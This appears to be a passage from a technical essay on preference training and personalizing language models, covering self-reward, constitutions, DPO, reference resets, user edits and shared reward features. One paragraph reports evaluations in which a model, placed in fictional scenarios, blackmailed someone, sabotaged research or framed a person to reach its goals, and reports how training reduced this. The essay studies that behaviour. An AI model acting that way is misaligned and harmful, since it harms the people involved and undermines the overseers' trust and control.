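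*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the repeated version of this process, in which each round's reward and reference model both come from the latest policy. It describes the reward as systematically adding probability to sequences that are already likely under the model. If every round reached its exact optimum with $\beta = 1$, three rounds would raise the original probabilities to the eighth power.

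This is useful when the model gives better responses higher probability. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. On a mathematics test, one model's correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. For a personal style, higher probability goes with a worse match, because the user's emails are distinctive in ways that a model gives low probability.

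Huang and colleagues also prove that filtering samples by self-reward and fine-tuning on the best is as efficient as any method can be in the worst case, provided the base model has enough coverage. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without that condition. Coverage here refers to the responses that the model itself rates highest, and exploration helps the learner find those whether or not the user would like them, so it doesn't necessarily close the candidate gap.

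A judge with written principles is a different kind of self-reward. It can give a high score to a response the model rarely writes, so Constitutional AI can make a rare behaviour common. The new information comes from the people who wrote the principles. The model of Yuan and colleagues also relied on human input, since it began with thousands of human-written examples.

The same reasoning sets a limit on what training can learn about one user. Let $W$ stand for the user's wishes, $C$ for the constitution, and $\theta$ for the trained model. If the user's wishes affect training only through the constitution, the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

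$$I(W;\theta) \;\le\; I(W;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. When the constitution was written without any knowledge of this user, the right side is zero. Users who love jokes and users who hate them get the same model, even if every pair contained a joke. That model may still adapt to them in conversation, but the preference training has not learned which of them is which.

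### How developers use constitutions now

Developers now use constitutions to write training data at least as much as to label it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent practice of training its models first on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, then on responses written to follow the constitution, and finally with reinforcement learning.

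Their experiments compare choosing among a model's usual responses with prompting it to write different ones. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, filtered by a judge to exclude bad behaviour, lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then had the model write responses with instructions about ethics in the prompt, and removed the instructions before training. Training on responses written with the best instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. Both training sets contained only good behaviour, but the responses written with instructions more often explained the reasons for it.

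Asking for better responses isn't always enough. In a separate dataset, a model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. It first wrote each response with the constitution's aims in its prompt, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view, a step based on the critique-and-revision idea from 2022. Training on the rewritten responses reduced the rate of bad behaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

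Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that a model falls back on habits from pretraining when its safety training covers a situation poorly. The earlier safety data was mostly chat, and the failures appeared when the model was acting on its own with tools. This is closer to prompt shift than to a candidate gap, although the remedy for both is to add what the data lacks.

Other recent work applies the constitution at more stages. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a version of Claude's constitution with 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, compared with the 16 short principles used in 2022. It puts only the relevant section in the prompt when a response is generated or rewritten. One model, Claude Opus 5, writes, rewrites and scores the data, so any blind spot it has can affect all three steps. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies a constitution to the pretraining data, well before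 preference pairs are sampled. In principle, this could change what the reference model tends to write and so narrow a candidate gap.

A constitution can also describe a particular taste. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions of about ten statements for 11 personas, including a humorous one that uses banter and brings levity to serious topics. The chosen responses came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered with the constitution in its prompt. The rejected ones came from the small model being trained, which answered without it, and no judge compared the two. After DPO, the researchers also fine-tuned the small model on its written reflections about its own character and on conversations it held with itself.

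To measure the change, they let each model choose between two traits, had GLM 4.5 Air guess which one the reply displayed, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same personas, so the models had moved towards the same character. The measurement depends on how GLM 4.5 Air interprets each trait, and GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the chosen responses used for training. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a taste from a description, but it can't show that the jokes would suit the person who asked for them.

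In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested deliberately arbitrary preferences. They wrote constitutions telling gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and American companies to foreign ones. They trained the model on documents about these rules and on answers it wrote with the constitution in its prompt, and also used reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The model rarely made these choices before training and nearly always did afterwards. Self-generated data can therefore instil a preference that a model lacked, if someone writes the preference down and the model can already produce the response. The cheese preference is an easy case because the model could already write the names of the cheeses.

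The user who wrote the ice cream emails could also write a constitution, and might think to mention jokes and capital letters in it. But Askell and colleagues define background desiderata as things a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals, and much of a personal style probably fits that definition.

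## How can comparisons be made to cover what the user wants?

A user who can't describe a style may still recognise it in a draft, edit a draft towards it, or have an old email that shows it. Remedies for missing coverage differ mainly in whether they collect such evidence. Some change only the training loop, so they can strengthen a signal already in the first pairs. Others add text or judgements that sampling from the reference model would not have provided.

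### Drawing new candidates as the model improves

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested how the importance of on-policy sampling depends on whether the best responses are common or rare under the reference model. Their simplest test used ten-token responses, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two known reward functions, one that peaked near the reference model's usual responses and one that peaked among responses it rarely wrote. They trained on the best of several samples and varied how often they drew fresh ones. Drawing fresh samples often helped with both rewards, but stale samples hurt much more when the best responses were rare.

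They then trained language models to aim for a particular length, so that they could check the true reward simply by measuring the response.

| Target | Labelled responses | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Ordinary lengths | Shorter responses, reached sooner |
| The dataset's average length (203) | Ordinary lengths | No clear difference |
| As short as possible | 95% artificially shortened | Shorter responses, with a bigger lead in learned reward |

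On-policy DPO did best in both shortening tasks, but all the methods did about equally well when the target was the average length. Developers, though, don't need new responses after every update. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did just as well on the first task when it used each batch for eight updates.

A preference for short responses is easier to learn than a preference for playful ones. Almost any two ordinary responses differ in length, so labels on them show that shorter is better long before the model writes anything very short. Two plain emails don't differ in playfulness, so labels on them can't show that the user prefers playful emails. In the length experiments, Tajwar and colleagues scored the fresh responses with a reward model fitted to the original pairs, so sampling new responses made better use of the old labels but added no new ones. If a reward model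 fitted this way gives playfulness no weight, it won't reward playfulness in new emails either.

Iterative preference training collects new labels in every round. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that fixed datasets almost never provide the global coverage that offline training needs. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with their methods, which include an iterative version of DPO, won 34.79% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, more than many larger models of the time.

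Asking people for labels in every round is expensive, so researchers often use a substitute for human labelers. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects pairs from the updated model's new responses but labels them with a reward model trained on the original human feedback. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but anything the original feedback missed about an unusual user's preferences would also be missing from the labels in every later round.

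Even if the user labels every round in person, the process may never get started. If the model writes a playful email once in 100,000 tries and the user labels 500 pairs per round, the first playful email would take about 100 rounds to appear on average. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every response scores either 0 or 1 and the basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, estimates a gradient of exactly zero from any batch without a correct response. With graded rewards, training continues, but the emails stay plain. The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO rules out this case by requiring a large enough first batch.

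### Moving the reference model

Developers can also periodically replace the reference model with the latest version, which loosens the KL penalty's tie to the starting model. For example, the user who gives the playful email a reward of 5.2 gives the plain, clear one 1.6. If the playful email starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 against the plain one, an ideal round of training with the right reward and $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies those odds by about 1,300, raising them to 1 to 75. If developers then replace the reference model with the newly trained one, a second round raises the odds to 18 to 1.

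Huang and colleagues show that such resets can also prevent a less obvious failure. They measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to see one of the best responses:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. In their counterexample, the starting model needs at most six draws to produce a best response, but REINFORCE makes the best response extremely rare before its probability recovers. For a final shortfall of $\varepsilon$, the number of draws needed along the way grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching it would see nothing wrong.

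The cause is easiest to see in a model with a separate score for each response. REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times how far its reward is above or below the average. The score of a common, fairly good response can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer, better one. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the model to improve much.

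Resets allow a strong penalty and continued progress together. If training solves each round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds and its shortfall are

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J^* - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \log C_{\text{base}}}{t}$$

where $J$ is now the expected reward without the penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that a similar guarantee holds when each round is only approximately solved. For most prompts, every version of the model then writes the best responses at least half as often as the original did.

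The bound on rounds depends on the logarithm of coverage, so a rate of one in 100,000 adds few rounds. It adds many samples, though, because the sample bound for the simplified version of PPO is proportional to $C_{\text{base}}$ itself. Resets preserve a model's existing coverage but don't add to it.

The theory also assumes that training receives the true reward. A reward model that has learned only about clarity scores the playful email 0.4 lower than the plain, clear one, which multiplies the playful email's odds by 0.45. With a fixed reference model, an ideal solution applies that factor once. Five rounds with resets apply it five times, making the playful email about 55 times rarer.

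Experiments with updating the reference model have had mixed results. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tried blending the current model's parameters into the reference at every step, and replacing the reference after a set number of steps. Its reported results supported updating the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another comparison in which a moving reference beat a fixed one. In DITTO, however, resetting the reference at every round made the results much worse.

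The small amount of data probably explains this. DPO's updates shrink once the model favours the chosen response much more than the reference model does. A reset returns that margin to zero, so training increases it again using the same seven emails, which encourages memorization. In the theory, by contrast, each round adds new responses with accurate scores. An experiment that varied the number of demonstrations, with and without resets, could test this.

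### Letting the user correct a draft

When a user edits a draft, the resulting pair contains text that the model might never have written. Misra and colleagues express this mathematically. Suppose that, whatever draft the user receives, there is a probability of at least $\gamma$ that they will turn it into the best response. Under a further assumption about which way edits tend to go, the edited texts are closer to the ideal policy than the drafts were:

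$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{edited}}, \pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{draft}}, \pi^*)$$

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. $\gamma$ describes the user's effort, so it can be large even if the model almost never writes the best response. A user who fully rewrites one draft in five would produce 100 playful emails from 500 drafts, while 500 ordinary pairs would probably contain none.

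Few people will edit large numbers of drafts just to train a model, but many edit drafts anyway to get their work done. However, Misra and colleagues trained on 10,000 edited emails and 20,000 edited summaries, all from simulated users, and one person would take years to produce as many.

How thoroughly people edit also affects which training method works better. One simulated user corrected only some of the faults in each draft. Fine-tuning on that user's edited emails reduced the editing needed on new drafts from 0.49 to only 0.45, while DPO reduced it to 0.34. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the faults left in the edited drafts, while DPO can use the fact that each edited draft is better than the original.

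Another approach, which needs no training, turns the edits into a written description of the user's preference. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 compares each draft with the edited version and describes the preference that would explain the changes. For a new task, the method looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and merges them into one, which GPT-4 is given in its prompt when it writes the draft.

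Over 200 emails, a simulated user's total editing fell by 73%, from 31,103 tokens to 8,391. An agent that knew the true preferences needed 1,851 tokens of editing. Putting the raw edits in the prompt barely helped with emails, so the improvement seems to have come from the written descriptions. For summaries, editing fell by 31%. One simulated reader wanted news retold for small children in playful language, and by round 115 the stored description included "playful language".

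However, these simulated preferences began as short phrases such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing", so they were easy to put back into words. A habit like writing "EYE SCREAM" would be harder to describe.

An edited draft also keeps some features the user never chose. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a simulated user wanted a summary for young children and received one in question-and-answer form. The user made the language suitable for children but kept the format, which was not part of its preferences. Baumler and colleagues saw a similar effect when real people edited model drafts.

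### Getting different candidates from a model

Sampling responses from several models is the easiest way to add variety, and it can change how DPO affects the probabilities of paired responses. When Tajwar and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from models of different abilities, the probability of the preferred responses rose. They attribute this to the greater difference between the paired responses, though the larger model may also have helped. But assistants share much of their default style, so adding more of them is more useful for improving general quality than for finding one person's voice.

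If the user can say what they want, the model can generate candidates to match. *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) adds the user's stated preference to the prompt and samples a first set of responses. A reward model picks the best one, and the language model writes feedback on it, then uses that feedback to generate a second set of responses intended to improve on it. The best response across both sets becomes training data.

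Researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data from three kinds of sampling, with 16 responses per prompt. They then compared its answers with GPT-4's on 200 prompts. The stated preference was for detailed, in-depth answers.

| How the training responses were drawn | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Preference stated only at test time | 30.8% |
| Preference also stated during sampling | 39.2% |
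| Preference stated, with feedback and refinement | 43.2% |

Random sampling stopped improving the model after one round, while both kinds of guided sampling kept improving it for all three rounds. Ye and Ng think the random samples were too poor to support further progress. The reward model already favoured detailed answers, so its preferences almost matched the user's in this test. A user who asked for jokes would need both guided sampling and a reward model that favours jokes.

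Negatively-correlated sampling means prompting the model for several different responses in one reply. This is useful when the user can't name the missing feature, but the responses may differ in ways that don't matter to the user.

### Giving the judge an example

A judge that doesn't know the user's taste might do better with an example of a good answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges on five datasets with human labels. With a reference answer from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it, the judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Weaker judges improved the most. When the judges instead chose the response more similar to the reference, agreement was 77.7%, and this variant might suit a user who cares about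 style.

The researchers then used reference answers from DeepSeek-V3 to train two smaller models. Each model first learned to imitate the reference answers, then wrote five responses to each prompt and judged them itself to provide preference data for DPO. The table shows the models' AlpacaEval scores.

| Stage of training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 14.4 |
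| Fine-tuned on the reference answers | 53.9 | 48.8 |
| Then DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| Then DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 70.0 |

Fine-tuning on the references added 29 to 34 points, while showing them to the judge added only 5 or 6. Fine-tuning can reduce a candidate gap because it changes what the model writes, whereas showing the judge a reference can reduce only a judge gap.

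Shi and colleagues also had a reference answer for every training prompt. A person with five old emails has no reference answer for most new requests, so the judge would have to recognise the style of those emails in an email about something else, which the experiments don't test.

### Choosing the pairs, or building them

A user's patience is limited, so it makes sense to ask about the pairs that would reveal most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs with a small expected difference in reward, because their outcome is the hardest to predict. It proves a bound on the number of labels, and this bound adapts to the difficulty of the problem. As with Shen and colleagues' method, careful selection can't help if every email in the pool is plain.

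Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get around this limit by generating the pair they need. Their method, PReF, scores each response on a handful of learned features. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between two responses' features and $H$ the information collected about this user so far, as defined earlier but with a small regularization term. PReF looks for the pair that solves

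$$\max_{y_1,\,y_2}\; \Delta\phi^\top H^{-1} \Delta\phi$$

PReF finds the direction in feature space where its estimate of the user's taste is least certain, then steers the model to write one response toward each end. If the user's taste for formality is unknown, for example, the model writes a formal response and an informal one. With these pairs, 15 answers from the user were as useful as more than 40 answers to random pairs. The method still fails to capture a taste for playfulness if playfulness isn't among the learned features, or if the model can't write playfully when steered.

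### Borrowing from other people's preferences

PReF learns those features from other users, which is how it manages with so few answers. It assumes that user $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of shared functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi_j$ come from many people's labels, and a new user supplies only the weights $\lambda_{ij}$. In tests on PRISM, using more than about six functions helped little. Estimating six weights from 15 answers is much more realistic than estimating the 4,096 weights of an embedding.

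*FSPO* (2025), which trains a model to adapt to a user from a few labels, points out that $N$ binary choices can separate at most $2^N$ kinds of user, so five choices can separate at most 32 and 15 at most 32,768. That is far too few to specify a writing style from scratch, but it may be enough to find the closest match among styles already found in other people's data.

Data from other users can make a new user's labels on plain emails informative about whether they like jokes, even if no joke appears in the pairs they compared. Suppose that 80% of earlier users who preferred informal greetings also liked jokes, compared with 20% of those who preferred formal ones. If the two groups were the same size, learning that a new user prefers informal greetings would raise the probability that they like jokes from 50% to 80%. This is only a guess based on the user's resemblance to earlier ones,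 and it would be wrong for one in five users who prefer informal greetings.

To test PReF on real people, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers. After 15 choices each, the volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The shared functions came entirely from simulated users, so data from real users might give better results.

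A separate test on PRISM, with models simulating the users, compared personalizing responses from users' choices with personalizing them from users' descriptions. Responses based on the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for their ideal assistant beat unpersonalized responses in 61.9% of comparisons. PReF's responses won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. The simulated judges may be more consistent than people, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen comparisons can be more useful than a user's own description.

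These results differ from the ice cream test, where 500 labels were not enough, probably because PReF starts with information from other users, builds pairs with large differences, and targets broad traits such as formality and length. Its simulated users had tastes drawn from only seven such traits.

A new user's reward can draw only on what earlier users' data contains. In *LoRe* (2025), a similar method, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so every new user's reward is a weighted average of the shared reward functions. If none of the shared functions rewards playfulness, the new user's reward won't either.

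*PerSPL* (2026) adds a pool of unlabelled responses. It predicts how each user would compare them and trains on only the confident predictions, treating them as labels. This could help a model learn more from a weak signal. But confident predictions about playfulness need some earlier evidence of how the user feels about it.

The available data is also badly suited to this kind of learning. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains reward models to adapt quickly to new users, tests on two datasets. After filtering, PRISM has 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and a set of Reddit summaries has only 40 people, with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. Shenfeld and colleagues say they relied on simulated users because few datasets have several people judging the same responses. Community Alignment has this overlap, so it should help.

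### Ten minutes of a user's time

| Remedy | What it changes | What it asks of the user | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw candidates | Later pairs | Labels in every round | The first batch has no trace of the wanted behaviour |
| Reset the reference model | How far training can move | Nothing | The reward is wrong, or the data is a few texts |
| Learn from edits | One response in each pair | Corrections to drafts | The draft's style survives the edit |
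| Use other models | Variety of candidates | Labels | All the models share a default style |
| Guide the sampling | Candidates | A stated preference | The user can't name it, or the model can't write it |
| Show the judge an example | Labels | One or more good answers | All the candidates are poor matches |
| Select pairs | Which pairs get labels | Fewer labels | No informative pair exists |
| Borrow from other users | What each label reveals | 5 to 20 labels | The user is unlike the earlier ones |

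Suppose the user with the ice cream emails has ten minutes, and choosing between two short emails takes 40 seconds. The user could then make 15 choices. If the unmodified model writes the 30 emails, and writes playfully once in 100,000 tries, the chance that at least one is playful is 0.03%. Editing five drafts would be better, but some of the model's courtesies would probably remain.

The better plan is to spend the first four minutes finding about five emails that the user wrote without a model's help and still likes, then put them in a capable model's prompt. In tests by Cho and colleagues, this alone let Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO's fine-tuned model in most comparisons.

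The remaining six minutes are enough for nine choices. The model should see the old emails when it writes those pairs, and should vary how playful the new emails are. If the funnier email always wins, the choices show little about how much the user values jokes. For the user with weights of 2 for clarity and 4 for playfulness, a half-playful but completely unclear email ties with a perfectly clear one that has no jokes. One label on that pair gives about 3.5 times as much information about the playfulness weight as a label on a pair of equally clear emails, one fully playful and one with no jokes. If the clarity weight is already known, nine labels on pairs like the tied one would estimate the playfulness weight as about 4, give or take 1.3.

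This plan combines results from separate experiments, and a different split might work better in a direct trial. Someone with no suitable old emails should write one or two from scratch instead of correcting a draft. If the service already has preference data from thousands of other people, and the user wants something common, such as shorter or less formal emails, 15 well-chosen comparisons may be enough.
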